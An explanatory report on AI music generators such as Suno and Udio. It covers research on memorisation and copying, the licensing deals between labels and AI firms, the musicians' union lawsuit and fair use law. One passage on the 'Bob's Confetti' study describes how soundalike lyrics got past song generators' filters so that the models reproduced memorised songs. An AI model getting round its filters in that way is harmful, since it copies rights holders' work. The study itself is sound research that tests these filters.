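*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the tests published by the developers of six music models, including YuE. The developers of three models (Jukebox, MusicLM and MusicGen) had compared each output only with the piece the model was asked to continue, not with the rest of the training data. Most of the tests also relied on the sound of a recording, so they would miss the same tune played on another instrument.

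Kim and colleagues, most of whom work for the South Korean company Neutune, then tested the company's generator, MixAudio. MixAudio produces single instrumental parts, such as a guitar line, to go with recordings that the user supplies. The researchers generated 994 parts and used four programs to search the training set for close matches. Three of the researchers listened to the 171 parts that the programs flagged and judged that 32 reproduced a training recording.

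In 31 of the 32 cases, the training set held a second copy of the recording the model had been given to follow, so the model may have been following its input. In the remaining case, it reproduced a recording it had not been given. The researchers ran that case eight more times with different random starting points, and the copy appeared every time, but it never appeared when they removed the accompanying music from the input.

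One unexplained copy in 994 is a low rate, but the true rate could be higher because the researchers listened only to the flagged parts. They did not test vocals, bass or drums, and they were checking their own company's product. On the same material, the older tests used for MusicGen and MusicLM found none and one of the 32 matches, respectively. A developer who relied on either test could have reported in good faith that a model copied almost nothing.

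Lyrics make copying more likely. In *Bob's Confetti*, Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025) replaced the words of famous songs with others that sound alike, such as "Bob's confetti" for "mom's spaghetti" in Eminem's "Lose Yourself". The new lyrics got past the filters of commercial and open song generators, which still reproduced the memorised songs. The paper also cites research in which MusicGen returned near-exact fragments of its training music when prompted with that music, and a study in which inaudible watermarks in training audio reappeared in the output.

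*Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) reports that repetition in the training data increases memorisation in AI models generally. Suno's reply about "Johnny B. Goode" therefore both helps and hurts its case. If hundreds of recordings of the song are online, the labels cannot prove that Suno used theirs, but the model may have encountered the tune hundreds of times in training. A little-known songwriter is probably safer from verbatim copying than Chuck Berry, although she may be just as exposed to competition.

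In July 2026 a Munich court rejected the companies' account for six songs, holding that two older Suno models, v3.5 and v4, had memorised and reproduced them. The judgment is not final.

The evidence suggests that the models mostly produce new music but have memorised some songs and can reproduce them when given specific prompts. Nobody has published how often Suno copies songs in ordinary use. If the rate matched that in MixAudio's test, which is far from certain, the 7 million tracks a day that critics attribute to Suno's users would include about 7,000 copies.

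### Shulman and the Warner deal

In 2024 Shulman wrote that Suno would pursue its mission "with or without" the major labels. By September 2026 he was presenting Suno as their partner. Suno released its v6 music models on 9 September with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe. Shulman called the arrangement "a blueprint for how AI and the music industry can strengthen one another", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), and said v6 would lead to products that earn money across the industry.

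He also defended the company in an interview published in Spanish, Infobae's *Tengo una visión del futuro* (2026). He said that people feel very good when they are creative and that Suno exists to give them that feeling. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, argued that labels should get involved early to have a say, because those that wait can only watch and sue.

The word "blueprint" was premature, since two of the three major labels had not signed up. Nine days after the launch, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reported a new suit in which Universal and Sony alleged that Suno had found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, had said that the company trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data, by which Suno means records of which of two generated songs a person preferred.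 If the older models generated those songs, v6 could in principle have picked up some of what they had learned, though this is speculation.

Suno made practical concessions. It capped the number of songs subscribers can download each month, promised to watermark its audio, and said it would retire its earlier models. It had already agreed to retire them in its settlement with Warner, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026). Suno conceded nothing about the legality of those earlier models, and its lawyers had again pleaded fair use eight days before the launch of the licensed ones.

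Licensing could make memorisation worse. The tutorial on music models cites a finding that memorisation in one common type of audio model grows as the training set shrinks. If v6 learned from fewer recordings than its predecessors, it may repeat them more often, though Suno would have paid for most of them.

### Musicians who use AI

Planet Money reported that independent musicians and Grammy-winning producers use Suno and Udio, as do hobbyists. Some professionals have publicly defended using AI, usually by comparing it with older studio technology.

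The rapper Tyga used AI to generate the retro synthesiser parts on his album *$tarface*. He called it a tool, "no different than when Auto-Tune came out", according to Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026). Auto-Tune, which corrects or distorts the pitch of a voice, also annoyed many people when it was new. But it needs a singer's voice to work on, whereas an AI model can supply a part that nobody played. A bought sample or a preset drum loop would be a closer comparison, and producers have used both for decades with little complaint.

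His critics mostly did not address the comparison. Pitchfork gave the album 0 out of 10 and called it "smug and complacent and depressing", and the singer Doja Cat insulted him for making an AI album. The album's quality does not show whether the tool is legitimate or where its training data came from. Luke Steele of Empire of the Sun has also said that he makes music with AI, but Euronews did not report why or for which tasks.

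The producer Timbaland said in October 2024 that he spent ten hours a day with Suno and that AI was "something that we need to use". Suno hired him as an adviser at about the same time, so he had an interest in promoting it. He has since launched a company, Stage Zero, whose first act is TaTa, which he describes as "a living, learning, autonomous music artist built with AI".

This defence differs from Tyga's and is hard to reconcile with it. Shulman has called Suno "a new kind of musical instrument", which implies that the user is the artist. If TaTa really is an autonomous artist, AI is no longer just an instrument, and Timbaland has built what the signatories of the ARA letter feared. Otherwise, people at Stage Zero are making TaTa's music, and the description is marketing. Calling the software a tool also does not answer Euronews's objection that AI acts compete with real artists for listening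 time and royalties.

The producer Metro Boomin sampled an AI-generated song within weeks of signing the ARA letter. The comedian King Willonius had made the song, "BBL Drizzy", with Udio, and Drake later rapped over Metro Boomin's track. Udio's lawyers cited the episode as proof of the tool's creative value. Metro Boomin may have been consistent, since he made a new track by hand from a recording that someone else had released. But if the letter's accusation about unlicensed training is right, the model behind his sample was trained on music without permission.

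AI is now common in new releases, though the number of musicians who use it is unclear. SubmitHub, a service through which musicians send songs to playlists and blogs, ran its own AI detector on over a million pieces of music. It classed 23.2% of the music released in July 2026 as fully AI-generated and another 15.3% as partly AI-generated. These figures depend on the accuracy of the detector, which SubmitHub promotes. SubmitHub also counted tracks rather than people, and a few enthusiasts with no other musical career could account for a large share of the total, since Suno's $24 monthly plan includes enough credits for 2,000 songs.

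### Tools that assist and tools that make the whole song

"Using AI" covers very different activities. Software that separates the instruments on an old tape works on music people have already written and performed. So does mastering software, which adjusts the loudness and tone of a finished mix so that it plays well on different speakers. Suno can generate the lyrics, melody, arrangement and performance.

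Many uses combine a person's own work with AI-generated music. MixAudio can add a guitar part to a band's own track, and a Suno user can set lyrics she spent months writing to music. The software replaces different work in each case. The Suno user wrote the words herself but didn't hire a singer or a band.

The artists who signed the ARA letter objected to only some of this, since their pledge concerns tools that undermine or replace human artists or deny them fair pay. A mastering program trained on licensed music would satisfy almost any reading of the pledge. It might take work from a mastering engineer, but the pledge does not mention engineers. TaTa is at the other extreme, because Timbaland presents it as an artist in its own right. Tyga's synthesiser parts are harder to classify. They may have replaced a keyboard player, but Tyga could say he would otherwise have used a preset.

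Universal and Sony quoted the ARA letter in their complaint against Suno. In its answer, Suno admitted only that the quoted words appear in the letter, but it agreed elsewhere in the filing that there is room for AI and human creators to build "a sustainable, complementary relationship". Most of the letter's signatories could probably accept that statement too, since it does not specify what work musicians would keep.

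## The record companies' case for licensing, and who may give consent

The record companies assume that AI music is here to stay. Their policy is to sue firms that take recordings without asking and to license recordings to those that pay. David Israelite, who leads the National Music Publishers' Association, told American music publishers in June 2026 that "Litigating against bad AI actors and licensing good AI partners is not in conflict" (NMPA, 2026).

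Musicians' organisations object to the labels' licences, though they have few complaints about the lawsuits. They think the labels have sold permission that was partly the musicians' to give and have not explained how they will divide the money.

### Suing some firms and licensing others

The labels' best example is Udio, which all three majors sued in June 2024. It has since moved from generating new songs in seconds to letting users remix existing, licensed ones, and Universal, Warner and many independents have signed with it. The labels can reasonably say that Udio had little reason to change until they sued. Another firm, KLAY, obtained licences from all three majors in November 2025, before launching anything.

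If the labels refuse to license their music to anyone and unlicensed generators keep running anyway, musicians face the competition and get none of the money, which is roughly why Warner's Robert Kyncl wanted to get involved early. But this argument depends on the labels' chances in court. If judges decided that training requires a licence, the labels could ask for far more money or force some generators to close. A label that settles early gives up that chance to avoid the risk of losing. Warner settled with Suno, while Universal and Sony are still suing.

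In their 2024 complaints, the labels also warned that AI recordings risked "overrunning the market for human-made sound recordings". Payment alone does not prevent that, because only restrictions on what users can make or distribute would reduce the number of songs. The conditions in these deals therefore matter at least as much as the price.

The labels also have less to lose than many musicians. A company with a large back catalogue can profit from licensing a record made in 1985 even if the drummer who played on it later loses work to AI music.

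### The deals and their terms

Universal settled with Udio at the end of October 2025. Universal Music Group (2025) announced a "compensatory legal settlement" and new licences for both recordings and compositions. The two companies planned to launch a licensed platform in 2026, but it had not launched by that September. It will reportedly be called Starstruck and have four modes (Cover, Reimagine, Remix and Create), each built around opted-in artists and recordings.

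Warner signed with Udio on 19 November 2025. Its agreement also ended a lawsuit and covered both recordings and compositions, according to Music Week's *Warner Music Group signs AI licensing agreement with Udio*.

Days later Warner became the first major label to settle with Suno. Most of the published terms concern Suno's users. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* reported that people on the free plan would be able to play and share their songs but not download them, while paying users would get a monthly download allowance. Paying users could also buy more downloads, so the allowance mainly determines when they pay extra, rather than how much they can download.

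As part of the same deal, Suno acquired Songkick, a concert-discovery service, from Warner. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Rolling Stone. Without them, neither an outsider nor a singer trying to check her share could tell how much of the value Warner received was for music and how much was for Songkick.

Smaller companies followed. Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent labels, reached a deal with Udio in January 2026, and the publisher Kobalt did so in April.

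On 21 May 2026 Universal and Spotify announced a tool for making AI covers and remixes. Spotify will sell the tool as an add-on to its Premium subscription. Artists and songwriters will choose whether to take part and will receive a share of the income, according to The Next Web's *Spotify and Universal sign licensing deal for AI covers and remixes*. The companies gave no financial terms or release date. Consent is relatively simple here because a subscriber picks a particular song and Spotify knows whose it is.

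The publishers' agreements came on 10 June, when the NMPA announced a deal with Udio and another, in principle, with KLAY. Both are templates that any member publisher can read and then join. Under them, songs and recordings would earn the same from training, whereas recordings earn more than three times as much as songs from streaming, according to Complete Music Update's *NMPA unveils AI licensing deals with Udio and Klay with 50/50 split* (2026). Israelite did not say whether publishers would also get half of the income from what users make with the models. If Udio's users mostly pay to remix songs, that income could be larger than the income from training.

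Sony has licensed KLAY, so it does not oppose licensing AI, but it has no agreement with Udio or Suno. It is the only major label still suing Udio. In July 2026, after a judge refused to let it add over 30,000 recordings to that case, it filed a second one, as Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reported. So far Sony has kept more strictly than Universal or Warner to the policy of rewarding firms that ask first, since both of those labels licensed a company they had accused of mass infringement.

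None of the companies has published what it pays or receives under these deals, or how a label will divide the money among its artists. The musicians' union complained in court that Universal and Warner had refused to say which recordings they were licensing, according to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*.

### The managers' letter of June 2026

The day after Universal announced its deal with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition, an American advocacy group, asked how artists would consent and what share they would get. Eight months later, on 22 June 2026, the European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA) organised an open letter to labels and publishers, which the coalition and ARA both signed.

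Music Week put the number of signatory bodies at 29, but its own list and the letter both have 31 names. At least 22 of the 31 represent managers. Managers usually take a percentage of what their artists earn, so they have a stake in the size of the artists' share. The signatories also asked AI companies to approach artists through their managers "where applicable". The letter represents managers at least as much as musicians, though that does not make the signatories' account of the deals wrong.

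The signatories wrote that major labels and publishers were sending artists and songwriters letters "informing them that they will be opted in" to AI uses by default, "with little actual choice offered". They said musicians signing new contracts were finding AI clauses among the standard conditions. Music Business Worldwide, which printed the letter in full, said Billboard had reported in April that such clauses were appearing in record contracts, especially in Germany and France.

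The letter has three main demands:

- **Consent and control.** Artists and songwriters must agree "actively and specifically" before anyone uses their work, voice or likeness with AI, and must be able to refuse without being punished for it.
- **Fair compensation.** Those who agree must share in the money, and must know what percentage goes to the creator, the label and the AI company.
- **Clarity and transparency.** Each request must name a purpose, and must explain the rights involved, how long the permission lasts and how to withdraw it.

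The signatories asked companies to promise "no default opt-ins" and "no forced AI clauses". These promises are much easier to check than the one ARA requested in 2024. An artist can see whether her label enrolled her without asking, but people could disagree about whether a tool "undermines" human artistry.

Some of the coverage made the letter sound angrier than it was. Music Week quoted a passage accusing the labels of "hypocrisy and an injustice", but that passage does not appear in the text Music Business Worldwide printed. It may have come from a press release or an earlier draft.

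The charge of hypocrisy may still have some merit. Record companies insist that AI developers ask before using music, and much of the industry opposed the British opt-out plan. A label that enrols its artists unless they object is taking a similar approach to that plan. Annabella Coldrick, who runs the British managers' body, said managers were asking labels for "the same courtesy" that labels expect from AI companies.

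The labels can answer that artists signed contracts with them and not with Suno. This difference is real, but it helps the labels less with older contracts, because the artists who signed them could not have had AI training in mind. New artists can at least see the clause on AI training before they sign, though whether they can refuse it depends on how much the label wants them.

The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), the labels' global trade body, replied that its members had sued infringers, pushed for legislation and developed licences to protect artists and songwriters. It accused some technology companies of the "wholesale theft of virtually every song ever recorded" and called for unity. The signatories already agreed with the labels about the theft. Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026)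 pointed out that IFPI did not answer the signatories' question, whether labels may opt their catalogues into AI deals unilaterally. IFPI conceded only that its members had "taken different approaches".

Complete Music Update also explained why the managers were in a hurry. The major labels and Spotify did not consult musicians when they worked out how streaming would pay in the late 2000s, and musicians have complained about the result ever since. According to Complete Music Update, the majors sometimes tell musicians to leave difficult questions about consent and money until the new business has developed. Musicians' groups think that by then the terms will be hard to change.

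### Who can agree to what

Training a model on a song involves at least two copyrights and may also involve the performer's own rights. Who may consent is different for each.

A label that owns the copyright in a recording can probably license its copying without asking the singer, unless her contract prevents this. The letter's signatories described artists and songwriters as the main holders of "many of the rights at stake", and listed moral, neighbouring, image and personality rights. Moral rights include the right to be named as the author and to object to mutilation of the work. Neighbouring rights belong to performers and producers, not songwriters. Both are much stronger in Europe than in the United States, although European performers often transfer their neighbouring rights to a label by contract. Coldrick's remark to the labels that "these rights are not yours to sell" is therefore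 too sweeping if it includes the copyright in recordings.

The case for requiring the artist's own consent is more convincing for voices. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) argues that owning a recording does not give a label the performer's right of publicity, and that "a copyright license is not a license of personal identity". If Udio wants to offer songs in a singer's recognisable voice, it may need her permission as well as the label's. She may already have given the label this permission in her contract, which is why the AI clauses matter.

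The major labels seem to accept part of this distinction. According to Complete Music Update, they have said they will get artists' consent for voice clones and songwriters' consent for AI remixes, but they are not seeking general consent before licensing music for training. That fits Warner's promise, made about its Suno deal, to give artists and songwriters "full control" over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions "in new AI-generated music". The list leaves out recordings, and the promise concerns what Suno's users make, so it leaves Warner free to license recordings for training.

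Planet Money, however, reported that Universal lets artists opt in or out of AI training. The two reports may be compatible, because a label that enrols everyone and lets them leave does give them a choice of sorts. Planet Money may also have meant the opt-in for Udio's remixing modes. It is hard to tell without the contracts.

The labels are giving permission to train without asking the artists, although that permission is harder to take back than permission for a remix tool. If an artist withdraws from a remix tool, the service can stop offering her songs the next day. Removing a recording's influence from a trained model is much harder, and the only sure method is to train the model again without it. Treating cloning and training differently still makes some sense, because a cloned voice trades on one person's identity, while a model learns a little from each of millions of tracks.

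The labels' best practical argument is that too many people are involved to ask each one for consent. A catalogue covers decades, and some of the performers will have died or be hard to find. If an AI company needed every musician's signature, it might train on the music anyway and risk a lawsuit.

The NMPA's deals weaken this argument a little. Each publisher can examine the terms and decide whether to join, so an opt-in scheme can work across much of the music business. But there are far fewer publishers than songwriters, and nothing in the announcement requires a publisher to ask its songwriters before joining.

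### The session players' lawsuit

Session players have a weaker position than featured artists. They usually work for a fee, own no part of the recording, and are often unknown to its listeners. The right of publicity is of little use to a violinist nobody could identify by ear. She has to rely mainly on her union's contract with the labels.

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents about 70,000 musicians in the United States and Canada, sued Universal and Warner in a New York federal court on 5 June 2026. It alleged that the labels had licensed its members' recordings to AI firms without paying or crediting the musicians. Universal had licensed Udio, and Warner had licensed Udio and Suno. The union wants a share of the labels' income from the licences and from settling their copyright suits, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US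 musicians’ lawsuit*.

The case depends on Article 21(a) of the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, the union's collective contract with the labels. The article applies to a "new use" of a recording, meaning a use for a purpose the agreement does not otherwise cover. For example, if a label licenses an old record for a film, the players receive a further payment at the rate in the union's film agreement.

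No such agreement covers AI. The union alleges that training a generative model "is not a purpose covered by the SRLA", which it must allege for training to count as a new use. Warner cited this as an admission. In a letter to the court on 10 July, Warner argued that Article 21 only refers to other agreements and in this case "has nothing to point to". It noted that Suno and Udio did not exist when the parties signed the contract in March 2023, and accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales".

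Warner also said that the union had no standing to sue, because musicians with no contractual right to the money had not been injured. That argument is circular, since the case is about whether they have that right. Warner's observation about 2023 is also slightly awkward for the labels in general, because if nobody had AI licensing in mind when signing that contract, neither did a singer who signed her recording contract in 1995. But the labels can say that ownership of a recording covers uses nobody had thought of, while a payment requires a rate.

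Universal made this point in its 5 August motion to dismiss the case. Its lawyers wrote that a payment tied to a non-existent agreement "is no payment at all", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*. Two Warner labels, Warner Records and Atlantic, filed their own motion on 14 August, after the union named them in place of the parent company.

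Judge Edgardo Ramos had already questioned both sides at a hearing on 21 July. The union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded that neither the contract nor any other agreement sets a rate for AI. The judge asked the labels, which were presumably benefiting from the licences, "why shouldn't you pay the authors of that music?" He also compared the dispute to the one over rap sampling, which unions, artists and labels eventually settled by negotiation, and asked why AI was different.

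Universal does not deny that session players should get something. When the judge suggested that the company was saying only that it had to work out with the musicians how they would benefit, its lawyer replied, "Exactly." But a rate agreed in future talks might apply only to future licences, and the players could then receive nothing from the 2025 deals.

The union replied to the motions on 4 September. At this stage it only has to show that its reading of Article 21(a) is plausible, not that it is the best one. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* describes several further arguments, some better than others.

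The union said the contract's sampling rules could provide a rate, because they apply when someone loads a piece of one recording into a computer and plays it back in a new song. That describes training poorly, since a developer typically uses the whole recording and does not play it back. It fits a remixing tool such as Udio's much better. The union has also argued that AI songs may end up on streaming services or in films, for which the contract already has rates.

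The union's argument about notice is stronger. It reads Article 21(a) as requiring labels to tell it about new uses, and that duty can apply even if no price has been set. It said the labels' reading would let a company escape liability for failing to give notice by never giving any. Warner answers that it has no duty to notify the union where no union agreement covers the use. Even if the union won only this point, it might learn which recordings the labels had licensed, which would help it in negotiations.

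Both sides also cite the contract's history. Warner's lawyer said that the sections on video games and foreign licensing came out of earlier disputes about whether any union agreement applied, which the parties resolved by bargaining. The union takes this as proof that the reach of its agreements was open to argument before anyone set a rate. It may be right, but the history also supports the labels' view that the parties should set a rate by bargaining.

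In its lawsuit against the labels, the musicians' union also quoted the complaints they had filed against Suno and Udio two years earlier, in 2024. The quotations included the charge about "massive quantities" of AI sounds diluting royalty pools, which the labels had taken from the ARA letter.

The parties were due to finish their written arguments on 11 September. News searches in early December 2026 found no ruling on the motions. The judge has paused discovery, so for now the union cannot use the suit to see the licences. The claim for payment looks difficult given what the union's lawyer conceded in July, but it could survive a motion to dismiss if the judge finds the clause ambiguous.

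### The union's campaign and the November talks

The labels and the union were already negotiating a new Sound Recording Labor Agreement when the union sued, and had exchanged proposals on AI pay by July. Universal complained that the union "chose this route during our collective bargaining negotiations". The union said it had little choice because the contract has no arbitration procedure.

On 20 October 2026 the American Federation of Musicians launched a public campaign, "Human Made, Human Paid". Its supporters include the jazz bassist Ron Carter and the singer Samara Joy. The union wants its members to be able to approve or refuse the use of their recordings for training, to be named when a developer uses those recordings, and to be paid from the labels' AI licences. The slogan "If AI learns, we should earn!" appears on the campaign's website, *Human Made Human Paid*.

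The right to refuse would be the biggest change. A record may have forty string players on it, and if any one of them could veto its use, labels would struggle to license large parts of their catalogues. The parties could agree to a vote or to collective approval by the union, but the campaign page does not go into such details. Payment is easier to negotiate because the contract already has rates for other new uses.

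The union scheduled talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records to resume on 3 November. News searches in early December found no announcement of an outcome. The union has not sued Sony, but a new contract would apply to Sony's AI licences as well.

Singers have already obtained some AI terms by bargaining. In April 2024 SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents vocalists as well as actors, reached an agreement with the same four companies. The agreement, which runs until 31 December 2026, includes requirements for "clear and conspicuous consent" and minimum pay, according to HITS Daily Double's *SAG-AFTRA, RECORD LABELS REACH PACT COVERING AI*. The labels therefore agreed to AI terms in a union contract before they had any deals with Suno or Udio, although a rule for one singer's voice is easier to write than a rule for everyone who played on a record.

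### Where the money from one recording goes

In a hypothetical case, a Warner label releases a pop song. A featured artist sings it, a union bassist played on it for a day's fee, and its only songwriter is signed to an independent American publisher. Warner licenses the recording to Udio, and the publisher joins the NMPA deal.

| Payment | What determines it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Udio to Warner | Warner's licence | Fixed by contract, but secret |
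| Udio to the publisher | The NMPA template | Equal to the recording's share for training; unknown for music that users make |
| Warner's income assigned to this recording | A formula that Warner has not published | Unknown |
| Warner to the featured artist | Her recording contract and Warner's policy on AI income | Her usual royalty is fixed; how it applies to AI is unknown |
| Warner to the bassist | Article 21(a) of the union agreement | Disputed, with no AI rate |
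| Publisher to the songwriter | Her publishing contract | Her usual share is fixed; the amount is unknown |

The third row could greatly change how much our song earns. Suppose Udio pays Warner $10 million to train on a million recordings. If Warner divides the money equally, our song gets $10. If Warner divides it by streams and our song accounts for a thousandth of them, it gets $10,000, and a recording that nobody plays gets nothing. Warner could also try to pay by each recording's influence on the model, but there is no accepted way to measure that. Paying for remixes is simpler because the user has chosen the song.

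If Warner chooses streams and the artist's contract gives her 20% of this kind of income, she is due $2,000. She may not receive it, because labels commonly keep an artist's royalties until they have recovered the advance they paid her. The bassist gets nothing if the labels are right about Article 21(a). If the union is right, the labels owe him an amount that the court or the parties would still have to work out.

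If the NMPA's equal valuation works as Israelite described it, the publisher also gets $10,000 for training and passes on the songwriter's share. But according to Complete Music Update, Udio's payments may cover training, making new versions and streaming them, and it is unclear how Udio will divide the money among the three. If Udio assigned only a small part to training, equal payment for training would earn the songwriter little.

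Settlement money compensates for past copying, so it may not count as licence income under an artist's contract. The union has claimed a portion for its members. Neither Universal nor Warner has published a formula that a songwriter like Tiffany Red could use to work out her share.

In many countries outside the United States, collecting societies control the rights that a developer needs to copy songs for training. A publisher cannot license those rights alone, and the songwriter's money may come through a society instead. Udio was still negotiating with some of these societies in June 2026.

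## Whether training on music without a licence is lawful

The labels can insist on a licence for training only if the law requires one. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether it does for a music generator, and the main case will not reach the question before the summer of 2027. In July 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled against Suno over six songs.

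A developer can infringe copyright by copying songs to train a model, or by giving users songs that are too close to the originals. It can also break a separate rule by getting round a website's protections to obtain the files. A company can win on one of these issues and lose on another, though press reports often treat them as one.

### Fair use and the music generator

In the United States, copying a whole song onto a company's servers is infringement unless the company has permission or a defence. Suno and Udio rely on the defence of fair use, which requires judges to weigh four factors together.

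Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to books in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a chatbot on lawfully bought books was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but largely because the authors presented too little evidence. Neither ruling binds the judges in the music cases, who sit in Massachusetts and New York.

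To assess the purpose and character of the use, judges ask whether the copier had a new purpose, which makes the use "transformative", and whether the use was commercial. Suno's best argument is that it copied recordings to work out how songs are put together, while people play them for pleasure. Alsup and Chhabria both found training language models highly transformative. Courts have also let software companies copy a rival's entire program to learn how it worked.

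The labels' best answer comes from a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph. The justices said that this factor will probably count against a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original. Suno copied songs that people listen to and sells songs for the same purpose. Chhabria noted that a model is less transformative if its developer trains it to make works like those it learned from. A chatbot can write emails and computer code as well as novels, but Suno only makes music, so the labels have a better case on this point than the authors had.

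The nature of the work favours the labels, though this factor rarely decides a case. Copyright protects creative works such as songs more strongly than factual ones. Suno can reply that it wanted only patterns nobody owns, such as how drums usually lead into a chorus. Chhabria rejected a similar argument from Meta, reasoning that the statistical relationships between an author's words are a product of the author's creativity.

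**Amount taken.** Suno copied whole recordings. It told the Munich court that fragments would not be enough, because a model has to learn how a song develops over several minutes. Alsup and Chhabria accepted that developers needed to copy whole books. Judges also look at how much of the original reaches the public, so Suno's position is weaker if its model reproduces songs it was trained on.

### Market harm

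The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the original or on its value. It matters most here because Suno's songs can take the place of the music it copied. Google once scanned millions of books so that people could search them. The courts allowed it partly because nobody could read a whole novel through the short extracts that Google displayed, whereas Suno gives its users whole songs. Judges must also consider what would happen if many companies did the same thing, so it is not enough for Suno to say that its own effect is small.

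Chhabria described three ways in which training might harm a market. The most obvious is that the model repeats a work, or comes close enough to replace it. Songwriters and publishers can use this argument, but the labels can make little use of it because American law allows soundalike recordings.

Training might also cost copyright owners the licence fees they could have charged. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count this loss. The usual objection is that the argument is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitles her to one, which is what the court has to decide. But the US Copyright Office said in its May 2025 report on AI training that unlicensed use should be harder to defend where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. The labels can now point to such a market, because several AI music firms have bought licences. Suno can answer that some of those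 firms signed to end lawsuits, so the deals do not show what anyone would pay freely.

The remaining harm is market dilution, in which a mass of machine-made works hurts the market for human ones even if none of them copies a particular work. The two judges disagreed about it. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well might lead to competing books. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison because one person with a model can produce countless works in very little time. He included songs among the works that AI could flood the market with, and thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases.

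The Copyright Office agreed with Chhabria about dilution, but admitted that the theory was "uncharted territory". Courts do not have to follow the Office. Chhabria's remarks on dilution did not decide his case either, because the authors suing Meta had offered almost no evidence of it. A defendant has to prove fair use, but Meta had produced evidence that its model did not hurt book sales, and the authors had no evidence to rebut it. The labels will need figures on lost listening or income, since the number of AI songs does not by itself show harm.

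The major labels are suing largely over well-known recordings, which may also make it harder to prove harm from market dilution. Judge Chhabria suggested that dilution might barely affect famous authors while keeping new ones from being noticed. If music works the same way, a star's hit is weaker evidence of harm than a track by an unknown artist.

### The first ruling from an appeal court

Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, built its search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence and ruled for Thomson Reuters. This was the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

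The Third Circuit described the Westlaw AI dispute as an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. That description helps the labels, which likewise accuse Suno of copying their property to build a rival. Madigan (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

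Suno can point out that Ross's tool helped lawyers find existing court opinions and did not write anything. A generator that produces new songs has a better claim to be transformative, though it may also do more damage to the market. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use and argued that the judges had misapplied merger, a doctrine that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. That objection would matter less for songs, because there are many ways to write a chorus.

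The Third Circuit covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, so judges in Massachusetts and New York may find its reasoning persuasive but do not have to adopt it.

### How the developers got the music

Anthropic had bought some of its books and downloaded more than seven million from pirate sites to build a permanent library. Alsup held that training on the purchased books was fair use, but that the pirated library infringed copyright. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

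Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about pirated sources. He thought that using one does not rule out fair use, since the fair use test is meant to determine whether the copying was lawful. The Copyright Office took a middle position, that knowingly using pirated works counts against a developer but does not by itself decide whether the use is fair.

Suno took its audio from YouTube, which lets anyone listen but tries to prevent downloads. A viewer sees one web address, while the audio file sits at a second, hidden address that YouTube generates with a frequently changing algorithm. The Munich judges found that Suno had circumvented this system, which engineers call a rolling cipher.

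Section 1201, a separate part of American copyright law, forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a work, but not technology that only prevents copying. Much therefore depends on which kind the cipher is. Suno can argue that the public already has access because anyone can play the song for free, while the labels can argue that the public has access only to a stream, not to the file. LG München I cited three American decisions that treated the cipher as an access control, but none of them binds the Massachusetts court.

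The circumvention claim could survive even if the court rules that Suno's training was fair use, because fair use is a defence to infringement and may not excuse circumvention. The claim is also narrower than the artists' complaint, because it would not apply to a developer that bought every download and then trained on their music without asking.

### The music cases so far

The major labels' suits are the furthest advanced of the American cases against AI music generators, but other copyright owners have brought their own.

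| Claimant and defendant | Court | What the claim concerns | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno (June 2024) | Federal court, Massachusetts | Training on 560 recordings, and circumvention | Fair use motions due in June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno (September 2026) | The same court | 60,202 more recordings | Suno has asked for a pause |
| Sony v. Udio (June 2024 and July 2026) | Federal court, New York | Training on recordings | Sony continues alone after the other majors settled |
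| Tony Justice v. Suno and v. Udio (June 2025) | Federal courts, Massachusetts and New York | Training on independent artists' recordings | Filed as proposed class actions |
| Jason Isbell and others v. Suno (2026) | Federal court, Massachusetts | Use of musicians' identities | Filed as a proposed class action |
| Round Hill v. Suno and Anthropic (August 2026) | US federal court | 500 compositions | Recently filed |
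| Sony and Warner publishers v. Anthropic (August 2026) | US federal court | Compositions | Recently filed |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court | Lyrics stored in a model and reproduced by it | GEMA won in November 2025; OpenAI has appealed |
| GEMA v. Suno | Munich Regional Court | Training, storage and outputs | GEMA won in July 2026; not final |

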